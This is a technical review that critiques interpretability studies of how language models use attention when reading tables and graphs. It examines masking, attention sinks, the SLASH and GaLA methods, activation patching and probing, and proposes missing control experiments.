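The researchers make a causal claim about attention, calling the three phases "functionally essential". To test this, they set attention to every table token to zero in one quarter of the layers at a time, using five models, three benchmarks and both formats. Masking the first or second quarter lowered accuracy by between 44 and 65 points. TAMA lost 58.8 points when the first quarter was masked and 56.3 when the second was, but only 6.5 when the last was. The other Llama models also lost little when the last quarter was masked, whereas the Qwen models lost a lot of accuracy whichever quarter was masked.

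The mask removes more than the attention pattern, because it stops the model from reading anything from the table in those layers. Bhandari, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of Language Models for Tabular Question Answering*, show how much accuracy depends on the table's content. When they deleted the table from WTQ questions, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 0.36 to 0.06 in models with more than 40 billion parameters and from 0.25 to 0.02 in models with fewer than 10 billion. When they removed only the correct answer from the table, on a subset of the questions, the shares were 0.07 and 0.03. A model that can't read one crucial cell thus does about as badly as a model with no table, so a collapse in accuracy under the mask doesn't show that a broad scan or a narrow focus was necessary.

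It also matters which tokens the mask affects, which the paper doesn't specify. If the mask also stops table tokens from attending to one another, then in the masked layers the activation at 52 can't take in information from "age" or "Ben", and the last token of a multi-token value can't take in information from the value's earlier tokens. Masking early layers would then damage the table's own activations, and later layers would have only those damaged activations to use.

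Neither the main text nor the appendices include a control mask. One could hide the 20 cells with the most attention in the middle layers and compare the result with that of hiding 20 others. One could also keep the table's total attention the same but spread it evenly over the cells, which changes the pattern without hiding the content.

The most informative result is that masking the table in the last quarter of the layers causes only a small loss in the Llama models. The mask is as drastic there as elsewhere, so it doesn't break a model at every depth. These models must have already extracted most of what they need from the table by that point. The result also casts doubt on the value-weighted contribution, which is highest for the table in these same layers. TAMA loses only 6.5 points when the table is removed there, so the answer doesn't necessarily depend on a large addition to the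 residual stream.

The study's other argument compares attention with answers. For 200 lookup questions, the researchers took the 20 cells with the most attention in layers 10 to 15. These cells matched the model's answer in 53.0% of cases for Llama and 43.9% for Qwen. How impressive this is depends on the size of the table. In a table with $N$ cells, 20 cells picked at random include a given one with probability $20/N$:

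| Cells in the table | Chance of including a given cell |
|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 100% |
| 42 | 48% |
| 100 | 20% |
| 200 | 10% |

The medal table has 42 data cells, so a random pick would do about as well there as the two models did overall. Many of the other tables are probably larger, since the benchmarks average 651 to 1,012 tokens per item, so the overall match may well be far above chance. But the paper reports neither a chance baseline nor table sizes. An even better test would count only the cell with the most attention and compare the result with that of a simple rule, such as choosing a cell from a row that shares a word with the question.

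When these layers attended to the correct cell, Llama's accuracy was 65.6% and Qwen's was 71.2%. The layers had missed the correct cell in 52.8% of Llama's wrong answers and 74.4% of Qwen's. For comparison, the match rates imply that the top 20 missed the cell in the model's answer in 47.0% of all cases for Llama and 56.1% for Qwen. This comparison is rough because the cell in the answer isn't always the correct one, but it suggests that misses are only slightly more common among Llama's errors than overall, while for Qwen the link between misses and errors looks real.

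Bhandari and colleagues studied the link between attention and errors by rearranging tables. They swapped rows or columns, transposed the table (turning rows into columns), or transposed it and then swapped rows or columns. Swapping columns hardly affected scores on WTQ, while transposing and then swapping columns lowered them from 0.36 to 0.24 in the large models and from 0.25 to 0.15 in the small ones. In Llama 3 8B, the rearrangements that changed the entropy of attention most also tended to lower accuracy the most, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

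That correlation comes from only five points, one for each kind of rearrangement, so 0.90 means the two rankings differ only in the order of one neighbouring pair. The reported p-value of 0.037 relies on an approximation that is poor for so few points. Of the 120 possible orders, 5 match at least this well, which gives an exact two-sided p-value of 0.083.

The same problem affects the search for sensitive heads. About 43 of 1,024 unrelated heads would be expected to reach a correlation of 0.90 by chance. The better evidence is that the correlation was positive in nearly all 18 combinations of six models and three datasets. An unfamiliar layout could still cause both the change in attention and the errors, without either causing the other.

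### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's output even before today's large models. In 2019, the usual text classifier was a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, with a single attention layer that combines the results. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

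Neither held consistently. The paper compared attention with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) ranged from -0.02 to 0.49 across datasets and classes. In simpler networks that process each word without its context, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.79. The correlation is lower with context because the activation at one word also contains information about its neighbours, just as the activation at 52 may contain information about the header.

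Jain and Wallace then shuffled the attention weights and kept everything else fixed. For one negative film review, this typically changed the predicted probability by 0.006. They could also often find weights very different from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. There were exceptions. In medical records of patients with diabetes, for example, a few telltale words seem to determine the prediction, and moving attention away from them changed it.

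In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had replaced the attention weights by hand, separately for each text. A trained part of the network normally computes these weights, and no actual model had produced the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation isn't false just because another one exists.

In their own tests, they first checked whether a task needs attention at all. When they made all the attention weights equal, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy on one class) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a set of news articles, so that dataset can't show whether attention explains a model's predictions. On the diabetes records, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also measured how much attention varies between networks that differ only in their random starting values.

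They then trained complete models to copy the original's predictions while using different attention, with considerable success. On the diabetes records, one such model kept an F1 score of 0.775 although its attention differed from the original's by 0.409, out of a maximum of 0.69. But a simple network that processes each word without context usually performed poorly when given adversarial weights of this kind. On the same records, that network scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with adversarial ones and 0.404 with equal ones. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter.

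The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both find that a model can reach the same prediction with different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter warn against treating attention as the one faithful account of a decision, though they think it can still offer a plausible one. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the attention layer may be unlikely to produce their alternative weights, and that gradients aren't a ground truth for importance either. Methods for explaining a model's output are generally prone to disagree with one another, as described in the subtitle of *Order in the Court* (2021).

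To apply Jain and Wallace's approach to a table, one would delete the cells one at a time and check whether the cells that receive the most attention are also the ones whose deletion changes the answer. One would then swap the attention weights on 34 and 52 in the middle layers while the model answers "How old is Ben?" If it still answers 52, the high weight on 52 in those layers doesn't explain the answer. The model might have copied the value in another layer or read it from a different token.

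The first test in Wiegreffe and Pinter's approach would be to spread the middle layers' attention evenly over the table. They trained their models with equal weights from the start, whereas imposing equal weights on a trained model could lower accuracy for other reasons, so unchanged accuracy would be more informative than a drop. A stricter test would be to fine-tune a copy of the model to give the same answers on every table with different middle-layer attention. To see whether the weights are a useful guide by themselves, one could take the cell with the highest weight as the answer and measure how often it is correct. *A Closer Look* includes none of these tests, so its three phases describe where attention goes but don't show that the answers depend on it.

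Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed attention inside language models, though on ordinary text. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which raised the average attention weight on these tokens by 16% to 24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or Llama 3.2 1B and showed signs of getting worse in Llama 3.2 3B, while gains and losses roughly cancelled out in OPT-1.3B. However, inserting commas at likely clause boundaries improved some predictions. They conclude that such tokens matter because of the information in their activations, not the amount of attention they receive.

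The change was small in absolute terms, from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in Llama 3.2 1B. The paper verified it only for tokens five positions back, not at the distances of 40 to 90 tokens for which it reports no effect, and ran the Llama models with only two random seeds. For tables, the result is mainly a warning about delimiters, since a pipe could hold a column count that a later token needs while receiving very little attention.

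## Measuring attention over a graph

A question about a table often has one right cell, so researchers can check whether attention goes to it. A question about a graph can depend on many edges at once, so researchers compare the whole attention map with the whole set of edges. The result depends on how they convert the edges into a matrix of the same shape as the attention map. Two recent studies converted the edges differently and reached almost opposite conclusions.

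### From a list of edges to a matrix

An attention map has one row and one column per token, whereas an edge joins two nodes that may each appear several times. Take the path a-b-c-d, written as (b, a), (b, c), (c, d), and ignore everything except the six node names. In the matrix below, each row is a token that attends and each column is a token it can attend to. A 1 means that an edge joins the two nodes, and a dot marks the token itself:

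```
     b  a  b  c  c  d
b    .
a    1  .
b    0  1  .
c    1  0  1  .
c    1  0  1  0  .
d    0  0  0  1  1  .
```

The upper half is empty because of the causal mask. Suppose a head at d puts 0.70 of its weight on the attention sink, 0.21 on the two mentions of c, which is d's only neighbour, and 0.09 on the other three names. If we exclude the sink, c gets 70% of the remaining attention, compared with 40% if the head spread its weight evenly over the five names.

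A head that follows edges could produce this result, but so could a head that prefers nearby text, because the two mentions of c are also the two closest tokens to d. A fair test compares linked pairs with unlinked pairs that are equally far apart in the text, across many graphs whose edges are listed in random order.

Distance matters because rotary position encoding tends to weaken attention between distant tokens. Loveland, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning*, estimate the share of a content-based attention score that survives at a distance of $\delta$ tokens as

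$$r(\delta) \approx 1 - \frac{\ln \delta + 0.577}{\ln b}$$

where $b$ is a constant of the encoding. With $b$ = 10,000, about 44% survives at 100 tokens and 19% at 1,000. The formula assumes that the match between query and key is spread evenly over the encoding's fast and slow rotations, so it describes an average tendency and individual heads can behave differently.

In some graphs, any ordering of the nodes puts some neighbours far apart in the text. If a node has 20 neighbours, at least one of them must be ten or more places away. With 100 tokens of text per node, ten places is about 1,000 tokens.

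Loveland and colleagues tested whether this affects answers. Their prompts listed the label and neighbours of each node in a small piece of a citation network, and Qwen2.5-3B had to name the most common label among one node's neighbours. They ranked the prompt's tokens by the attention each received from the last token, using one late layer and a quarter of its heads. Neighbours ranked lower when they were farther from the node in the text. At similar distances, they also ranked lower when the model answered incorrectly.

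### Attention that doesn't follow the edges

In *Attention Mechanisms Perspective*, Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on four datasets. Their inputs are like LLaGA's trees, in which each node is a single token. The inputs include no list of edges, so the model has to learn from the layout which nodes belong together.

According to the study, the model recognises graph tokens and captures their interactions with the prompt text, but it handles the relationships among nodes poorly. Attention between nodes was U-shaped, high at both ends of the sequence and low in the middle, instead of following the graph's structure. Accuracy held up when the researchers disrupted the links. They also describe a "skewed line sink", a slanted line of high attention in the attention map. If a line is parallel to the map's diagonal, each token attends to the position a fixed number of tokens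 back, whatever token is there.

Guan and colleagues then restricted which nodes could attend to each other during training. Intermediate attention windows worked better than allowing all connections or only the graph's own edges, and models trained this way could return to unrestricted attention when answering.

The results on disrupted links fit those of Xu and colleagues, whose models did at least as well with randomly sampled neighbours as with LLaGA's tree on most datasets. The U-shape is weaker evidence, because an attention sink at the start of the sequence and a preference for recent tokens would produce it with any content, including a list of unrelated words. The study also averages its maps over all heads and layers, so a few heads that followed the edges would barely affect them. If 20 of a model's 1,024 heads each gave linked nodes an extra 0.30 of their attention, the average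 would rise by only 0.006.

Padding is another complication, because LLaGA-style inputs have a fixed length and use filler tokens in place of missing neighbours. In *When Graph Tokens Sink*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined LLaGA with 111 graph tokens per node and looked for sinks by their unusually large activations. The two strongest sinks were always filler, and they received more attention when the neighbourhood contained fewer real nodes. An attention map averaged over many neighbourhoods therefore partly reflects how much filler they contain.

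Zhang and colleagues also removed tokens to see which ones matter for classifying nodes (accuracy in %):

| Change to the graph tokens | Arxiv | Cora | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 88.4 | 94.6 |
| Remove the two strongest sinks | 77.0 | 88.0 | 95.0 |
| Remove two random other tokens | 74.4 | 80.5 | 89.2 |
| Swap two sinks with two other tokens | 76.6 | 87.7 | 94.1 |

So LLaGA does use some of its graph tokens. It seems to rely much less on their positions, although those positions encode the tree.

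### A sawtooth in the middle layers

In *SLASH the Sink*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how models that had not been fine-tuned on graphs process graphs written out as edges. They report that Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and other models "spontaneously reconstruct the graph's topology internally". The evidence is concentrated in certain heads in the middle layers, where they say the attention sink drowns it out.

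To make the pattern visible, they first rearrange the list so that all edges with the same source (the node written first) stand together. Their matrix then has a 1 wherever two tokens belong to edges with the same source. In the running example, b is the source of the first two edges and c of the third:

```
     b  a  b  c  c  d
b    1
a    1  1
b    1  1  1
c    1  1  1  1
c    0  0  0  0  1
d    0  0  0  0  1  1
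```

Each source produces a triangle along the diagonal, and a longer list produces a sawtooth row of triangles. Liu and colleagues found this shape in the attention maps.

They look for such heads in two stages. Heads with simple attention patterns drop out first, judged by an entropy computed from the singular values of the map. For each remaining head, they keep the $k$ largest weights, where $k$ is the number of ones in the target matrix, and fill small gaps in the result. The score is

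$$C = (1 - E_{in})(1 - E_{out})$$

where $E_{in}$ is the share of target entries that the head misses and $E_{out}$ is the share of other entries that it wrongly fills. A head that finds 90% of the target and fills 20% of the rest scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. An automatic threshold then separates high scores from low ones.

### What happens when the sink shrinks

Liu and colleagues split a head's output at token $i$ into the sink's contribution, the contribution of earlier tokens from the same source, and everything else. They drop the last part as noise, which leaves

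$$h_i = \lambda v_0 + (1 - \lambda)\, h_i^{topo}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the sink's share of attention, $v_0$ is its value vector, and $h_i^{topo}$ is the weighted average over the same-source tokens. For two tokens with equal $\lambda$, the term $\lambda v_0$ cancels when we subtract one output from the other:

$$\lVert h_k - h_l \rVert = (1 - \lambda)\,\lVert h_k^{topo} - h_l^{topo} \rVert$$

The sink could make different nodes look alike by shrinking the distances between their outputs. With a sink share of 0.8, two outputs that would be 10 units apart without the sink are 2 apart. The Dirichlet energy, which adds up squared distances between neighbours, falls to $0.2^2 = 0.04$ of its sink-free value.

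The proposed remedy, SLASH, multiplies the sink's weight by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 and shares out the freed weight among all other tokens in proportion to what they already have. Distances grow by the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{1 - \gamma\lambda}{1 - \lambda}$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the sink's share falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the rest grows from 0.2 to 0.6. This is an increase by a factor of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so the distance between the two outputs grows from 2 to 6 units and the Dirichlet energy rises ninefold.

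These numbers depend on three assumptions, one of which is that the sink receives the same share of attention at every token. If it receives 0.8 at one token and 0.7 at another, their outputs will differ even when their neighbourhoods are identical, so distance no longer reflects only the graph.

Another is that the dropped attention doesn't matter. In Llama 3.1 8B it amounts to between 9.7% and 11.4% of the total across five tasks, and in Qwen3-8B to between 17.4% and 21.8%. That is small next to a large sink but not necessarily next to the graph's share. If the sink took 0.80 in Llama and the dropped part 0.11, the same-source tokens would get 0.09. SLASH would then triple both parts alike, so within a head the graph would stand out from the noise no better than before. Nor is the noise all noise, because when Liu and colleagues removed it along with using SLASH, Qwen3-8B's accuracy at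 detecting cycles fell from 90.5% to 83.8%. (Llama's rose slightly, from 68.0% to 68.6%.)

The formulas also cover only the head's output. The model adds that output to the residual stream and rescales the sum before the next step, so tripling the output doesn't triple distances in the activations. It increases the attention layer's contribution relative to what was already in the stream. Since the sink's value vector is usually short, SLASH comes close to simply scaling up a layer's attention output. The paper doesn't include the obvious control of multiplying the attention output by the same factor while leaving the weights unchanged.

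### Gains by task and model

For each combination of model and task, Liu and colleagues chose $\gamma$ on a separate set of 100 examples. They applied it to every head in any layer that contained a selected head. These are the results on GraphInstruct, a benchmark of graph problems (accuracy in %, without and with SLASH):

| Task | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
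| Cycle | 18.0 → 57.3 | 66.0 → 68.0 | 64.5 → 69.0 | 39.5 → 90.5 | 54.5 → 74.0 |
| Connectivity | 34.0 → 34.0 | 73.0 → 79.7 | 42.0 → 38.8 | 53.7 → 85.8 | 21.7 → 73.3 |
| Two groups | 0.5 → 23.5 | 23.5 → 54.7 | 4.8 → 19.5 | 17.7 → 57.0 | 15.5 → 15.5 |
| Hamilton path | 9.2 → 27.8 | 30.5 → 31.5 | 22.3 → 29.0 | 17.7 → 31.8 | 19.0 → 24.7 |
| Subgraph | 0.0 → 26.8 | 38.5 → 56.0 | 0.5 → 14.5 | 21.5 → 58.8 | 58.8 → 58.8 |
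| Topological order | 4.5 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 2.2 | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 1.8 → 10.0 |
| Shortest path | 3.0 → 3.0 | 1.8 → 1.5 | 1.8 → 2.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 2.5 → 3.7 |
| Triangle | 0.0 → 4.8 | 1.8 → 5.2 | 0.0 → 0.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 1.3 → 1.3 |
| Maximum flow | 7.5 → 11.3 | 12.8 → 17.5 | 0.0 → 1.5 | 6.2 → 6.2 | 6.8 → 7.0 |
| Average | 8.5 → 21.4 | 28.2 → 35.2 | 15.1 → 19.5 | 17.4 → 36.7 | 20.2 → 29.8 |

The averages rose by 4.4 to 19.3 points. Three GraphWiz models, fine-tuned on this kind of problem, changed by half a point or less on average. Liu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already aligned these models' attention with the graph.

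All the large gains are on the first five tasks, which have yes-or-no answers. The other four require a number or an ordering, and no gain on them exceeds 8.2 points. Shortest-path accuracy never gets above 3.7%. Some of these four tasks are also harder because they need arithmetic, but a model that had regained access to the graph might still be expected to do better at finding distances.

The starting score of 0.5% is too low to come only from misunderstanding the graph, since guessing on a yes-or-no question should give about 50% if the classes are balanced. The model must mostly be failing to give an answer that counts. The molecule benchmark shows this more clearly because its prompts ask only for "Yes" or "No". Qwen3-8B started at 0.3% on both HIV and Tox21, two tests of biological activity in that benchmark, and SLASH raised its scores to 67.0% and 48.5%, respectively.

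Many of the molecule scores also look as if the model gave the same answer every time. On HIV, three unmodified models all scored exactly 93.2%, while MolecularGPT, a model specialised in molecules, scored 6.8%. The two figures add up to 100%, as they would if the three models always answered "No" and MolecularGPT always answered "Yes". On BBBP, which concerns the blood-brain barrier, four models scored 43.0% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.0% when the intervention covered all layers, which also add up to 100%. SLASH may therefore have raised Qwen3-4B's HIV score from 11.3% to 93.5% mainly by making the model answer "No".

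This doesn't explain every gain. Qwen3-8B's 90.5% on cycles is close to the GraphWiz models' scores of about 87% to 92%. But the results don't include the score from always giving the same answer, or the share of replies in a valid format, so it's unclear how much of the improvement has to do with graphs.

### Does the model rebuild the graph?

The sawtooth doesn't require a model to work out any connections, because its target matrix depends only on which edges share a source, which is already explicit in the text. The triangle (b, a), (b, c), (c, a) has exactly the same matrix as the path (b, a), (b, c), (c, d), so a head could match it perfectly and contain nothing that distinguishes the two graphs. The matrix also has a 0 between the second c and b, although the model needs that entry to follow the path from d back to b.

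Liu and colleagues also show that a node-by-node matrix derived from attention resembles the true adjacency matrix for an example graph. But the text places the two ends of every edge next to each other, so attention to the previous name is enough to recover the edges.

Grouping the edges makes the sawtooth easy to produce, because same-source tokens are now neighbours in the text. Consider a head that ignores content and attends only to nearby tokens. In the running example, the target has 13 ones among the 21 entries that the causal mask allows. Suppose the head's 13 largest weights are the six on the token itself, the five on the previous token, and the two earliest of those on the token before that. It then hits 12 target entries and fills one of the other eight, so before any gap-filling it scores

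$$C = \frac{12}{13} \times \frac{7}{8} = 0.81$$

If the list is shuffled to (b, a), (c, d), (b, c), the target still has 13 ones, but some are far from the diagonal. The same head hits only nine of them and fills four of the eight zeros, so its score drops to 9/13 × 4/8 = 0.35. A head that groups tokens by source would score 1 on both lists.

Shuffling the edges and recomputing the scores is therefore the most important control. The paper shuffles the edges but then measures only accuracy, not the scores. On ungrouped lists, SLASH raised Llama 3.1 8B from 24.3% to 54.8% on the two-group task and Qwen3-8B from 17.5% to 59.3%. These gains don't establish that the selected heads are fundamental to structural reasoning and don't just detect a pattern created by the grouping, as Liu and colleagues conclude, because SLASH changes every head in the chosen layers. When they changed only the selected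 heads, Llama rose only to 32.5% on the two-group task, and Qwen3-8B fell from 17.7% to 9.8% on that task and from 39.5% to 14.3% on cycles.

The paper does not report two further controls that would keep the layout but remove the graph. The first would fill the brackets with unrelated words, as in (lamp, river), (chair, cloud), to check whether the teeth remain. The second would repeat the first word, as in (lamp, river), (lamp, cloud), to test whether a head is just matching identical tokens.

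They are worth running. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, found heads in Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B that attend a fixed number of tokens back, even when the prompts were random. In these heads, every token has nearly the same query and nearly the same key, so almost all the variation in attention comes from position. One fixed offset gives a thin line rather than a triangle, but several short offsets together give a band along the diagonal, as the content-blind head above does.

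Liu and colleagues recognize part of the problem. They note that a map with large values mainly on the diagonal can score well if one compares raw weights with the target, and they say their thresholding and gap-filling are more robust. Their evidence is that layers chosen this way lead to higher accuracy, but this doesn't show that near-diagonal heads fail the test.

### How far the two studies conflict

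| | Guan and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on graph data | Llama 3 and Qwen3, without graph training |
| Input | One token per node, no written edges | A list of edges, grouped by source |
| Attention examined | Average of all heads and layers | Selected middle-layer heads |
| What would count as a match | Nodes attend according to graph structure | Tokens attend within edges that share a source |

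Both sets of observations can be true, since a few heads may group the tokens of an edge list while average attention between LLaGA-style node tokens follows position. The studies conflict in their general claims, one that language models fail to adapt to a graph's structure and the other that they spontaneously rebuild it. Neither study measures enough to support its claim for language models in general. Liu and colleagues' claim goes further beyond the evidence, because so far the sawtooth shows only that some heads group text that belongs together.

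Loveland and colleagues take a middle position, that models can use written edges but lose track of distant ones. Their method, GaLA, adds a bonus to the attention score between tokens of different nodes. The bonus equals a head-specific strength divided by the distance between the nodes in the graph. On the neighbour-label task with Cora, GaLA raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 83.3% to 90.4% and Ministral-3B's from 69.3% to 87.9%. On ordinary node classification, the gains were at most 5.0 points.

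The researchers compute the bonus from the true graph, so these gains show that a model can benefit from graph-shaped attention, but not that it had produced any itself. Qwen2.5-3B's score of 83.3% without help may not mean that it finds many of the neighbours on its own. Linked papers in Cora usually share a label, so a model could often be right by naming the most frequent label in the whole prompt.

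To test whether the two studies conflict, one could score each head separately on shuffled edge lists, comparing its attention to linked and unlinked nodes at equal distances in the text. Even if no head attended more to linked nodes, the model might still use the graph. El et al. (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, studied transformers built for graphs and found that when every node could attend to every other, the learned attention tended not to correlate with the input graph. On graphs where linked nodes tend to differ in class, variants of these models also reached similar accuracy with different patterns of information flow.

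## Changing activations to find out how a model locates a cell

Researchers change one of a model's activations in the middle of a run and compare its answers with and without the change. Probes and attention maps don't show this effect. *How Do Language Models Understand Tables?* uses this method on a single task, in which the model returns the value at a named row and column.

The researchers generated 500 tables with 4 to 20 rows and 4 to 20 columns. They filled the tables with random values from 83 categories, such as fabrics and gemstones, so that no model could answer from memory. A typical question is "what is the value of element for director?" Each prompt begins with one solved example. Of the five models, they concentrated on Qwen3-4B, which got 90.0% of the answers right.

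### Activation patching and the effect score

Activation patching starts with two runs that have different correct answers. Suppose the question in the clean run is about Ben's age in the running table (52), and the question in the corrupted run is about his city (Rome). The researcher repeats the corrupted run, but overwrites the activation at one token and one layer with the activation from the clean run, then lets the rest of the run continue as usual. If the answer changes from Rome to 52, the copied activation contained the information the model needed to distinguish the two questions.

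Most patches change the answer only partly, so studies measure logits, the raw scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. The logit difference (LD) here is the logit of 52 minus the logit of Rome. The effect score is the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{patched} - LD_{corrupted}}{LD_{clean} - LD_{corrupted}}$$

Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run, which makes 52 about 55 times as probable as Rome, and -3 in the corrupted run, which makes Rome about 20 times as probable as 52. If the patch raises the difference from -3 to 2.6, the score is (2.6 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.8. A patch that leaves the difference at -3 scores 0, one that raises it to 4 scores 1, and one that raises it further scores above 1.

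Scores in the middle are ambiguous. A patch that merely disrupted the model's computation, leaving 52 and Rome equally probable, would bring the difference to 0 and score 3/7, or 0.43.

A patch can also go from the corrupted run into the clean one. This tests whether the model needs the original activation, whereas patching in the other direction tests whether the activation is enough to restore the answer. The main text of the study describes patches into the clean run, but its formula doesn't fit that description. If patches went that way, one with no effect would leave the logit difference at 4 and score 1, so almost every token would look decisive. But the study treats scores near 0 as no effect, and its appendix says that a score near 1 means the patch fully recovers the correct logit difference. The patches must therefore go from the clean run into the corrupted one.

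### Whether the question came first

In the main patching experiment, the table is the same in both runs and only the question differs. If the table came before the question, the causal mask would make the activations at every table token identical in both runs, so patching them would change nothing.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the table or the question comes first in the prompt. Its prompt formula and list of token positions put the table first, but its sample prompt puts the question first. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, the question must have come first, because patches at the target cell have large effects in the middle layers.

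Another experiment in the paper seems to need the opposite order, with the table before the question. It ranks heads by the attention weights from the question's words to the matching headers in the table. If the question came first, the causal mask would make all of these weights zero. Either the researchers used two kinds of prompt, or the paper describes this attention in the wrong direction. Qwen3-4B's accuracy before any intervention also varies between experiments (90.0%, 94.4% and 72.6%), and the paper doesn't explain why.

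### Three stages in Qwen3-4B

In layers 1 to 16, patches work best at the words in the question that name the row and the column. In layers 17 to 23, they work best at the target cell. From layer 24 on, patches in the question or the table have almost no effect, because the answer has already moved to the last token of the prompt. The researchers call these stages semantic binding, coordinate localization and information propagation. (The attention study also found a focus on relevant cells in the middle layers.)

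The first and last stages aren't specific to tables. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports patching experiments on prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the model should continue with "linguist". In one run, "actor" replaces "linguist". The position where a patch works moves from the subject in early layers to the final token in late layers.

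The middle stage is more informative. When the question comes before the table, copying the activation at 52 into a run that asks for Ben's city can mark 52 as the wanted cell. This shows that Qwen3-4B identifies the target at the cell itself, but not how it finds that cell.

The study offers further evidence for each stage. For the first, it compares the activation of the column name in the question with those of all the headers. In the early layers, the most similar header is nearly always the right one. But the questions repeat the header word for word, so the two tokens start with the same embedding and would match even if the model did nothing. A question like "How old is Ben?", which doesn't contain the word "age", would be a better test.

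For the middle stage, the researchers average a head's queries over all questions about column $j$ and its keys over all cells in column $l$. They then apply rotary encoding to these averages, using the column numbers as token positions, and multiply them. In the 20 heads they selected, the product is highest when $j$ and $l$ are equal. This result is close to circular, because they chose the heads for having that pattern. The model itself also never uses column numbers this way. However, the selection criterion doesn't guarantee which layers the heads are in, and 90% of them are in layers 17 to 23.

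In the last stage, three heads at the final token attend strongly to the target cell in over 70% of the samples, and patching them moves the answer in the expected direction. These heads may not be specific to tables either. An appendix to *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* reports that the most active heads in table tasks largely overlap with "retrieval heads", which copy information from earlier in a text, even in models with extra training on tables. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that models fetch a cell's value in much the same way as a fact from a paragraph.

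### Reading the column number at cells and at delimiters

Linear probes on Qwen3-4B's cell tokens do best at layer 17, with an R² of 0.954 for columns and 0.809 for rows. In a table with 20 columns, an R² of 0.954 still means a typical error of more than one column. The predicted column rises along each row and drops back to zero at the start of the next, while the predicted row rises in steps. The researchers interpret this as a counter that resets at the end of each row. But the true column numbers follow the same sawtooth pattern, so any accurate probe would produce it, however the model computes them. The predictions also become less accurate as tables grow.

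The reported R² of 0.809 for row position is oddly high. The study scales each row number by the size of the table, so that labels run from 0 to 1. A cell in the third row has the label 0.67 in a table of four rows and 0.11 in a table of 20, but when the model reads that cell, it hasn't yet read how many rows follow. If table lengths are spread evenly from 4 to 20 and every cell counts equally, even a probe that knew the exact row number could only reach an R² of about 0.74.

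One possible reason is that the researchers split individual tokens at random between training and test sets, rather than whole tables. A probe could then learn to recognise a table and predict its length from that. Another is that they used different labels from those in the appendix. The column score doesn't have this ceiling, since the model can get the table's width from the header row, but the same data leak could inflate it.

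Probes on the delimiters succeed in much earlier layers than probes on the cells. For columns, the delimiter probes reach an R² above 0.95 in the first few layers, whereas the cell probes level off only after layer 15. The same delay appears with CSV and HTML tables. The researchers infer that the model computes the column number at the delimiter and then passes it to the cell. The delay is consistent with this, but it could also arise because every pipe starts from the same embedding, while the cells' varied contents make the column number harder for a linear probe to detect.

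To test which column numbers matter, the researchers ranked attention heads by how well probes could predict row and column indices from them. They did this once at cell tokens and once at delimiters, and took the top 20 heads from each ranking. They then swapped rows or columns of the table without changing the question, and copied the selected heads' activations from the run with the original table into the run with the swapped one. These are the effect scores:

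| Where the probes were trained | Column heads | Row heads |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 0.025 | 0.006 |
| Delimiters | 0.958 | 0.527 |

Probes on cell tokens and delimiter tokens eventually reach similar peak scores, but in this test the 20 heads chosen with cell probes have almost no effect on the answer, while the column heads chosen with delimiter probes restore nearly all of it. A researcher who had trained probes only on cells, which seems the obvious place to look, would have picked only those 20 heads.

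The experiment doesn't establish the study's conclusion that delimiters are the causal origin of the column count and that cells only receive it. According to the paper, the researchers patched both sets of heads at the target cell, so the score of 0.958 comes from changing what some heads do at a cell. Something in the cell's own activation therefore matters a great deal. It may even be the column number, supplied by heads other than those the cell probes picked out.

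The low scores could also result from redundancy. If 40 heads all wrote the same column number into the cell's activation, patching 20 of them might not be enough to change the answer. A score near zero shows that these heads can't restore the answer by themselves, but the model may still use them.

Depth could also contribute to the gap. Delimiter probes succeed in early layers and cell probes only in later ones, so the two sets of heads may come from different parts of the model. A change in an earlier layer can affect more of the layers that follow. The paper doesn't list the layers of these heads or give a score for 20 random heads from the same layers.

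It is also unclear whether the headers moved along with the columns. If they did, Ben's age would still be 52 after the swap, so the clean and corrupted runs would hardly differ, and computing the score would mean dividing by a number close to zero.

A direct test would be to copy the activation of the pipe before Rome onto the pipe before 52, ask for Ben's city and see whether the model answers 52.

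Better evidence for counting comes from a simpler experiment, in which the researchers changed the text of the target row (accuracy in %):

| Inserted text | Before the target column | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| Extra pipes | 26.2 | 68.8 |
| Random characters of the same length | 66.5 | 68.0 |

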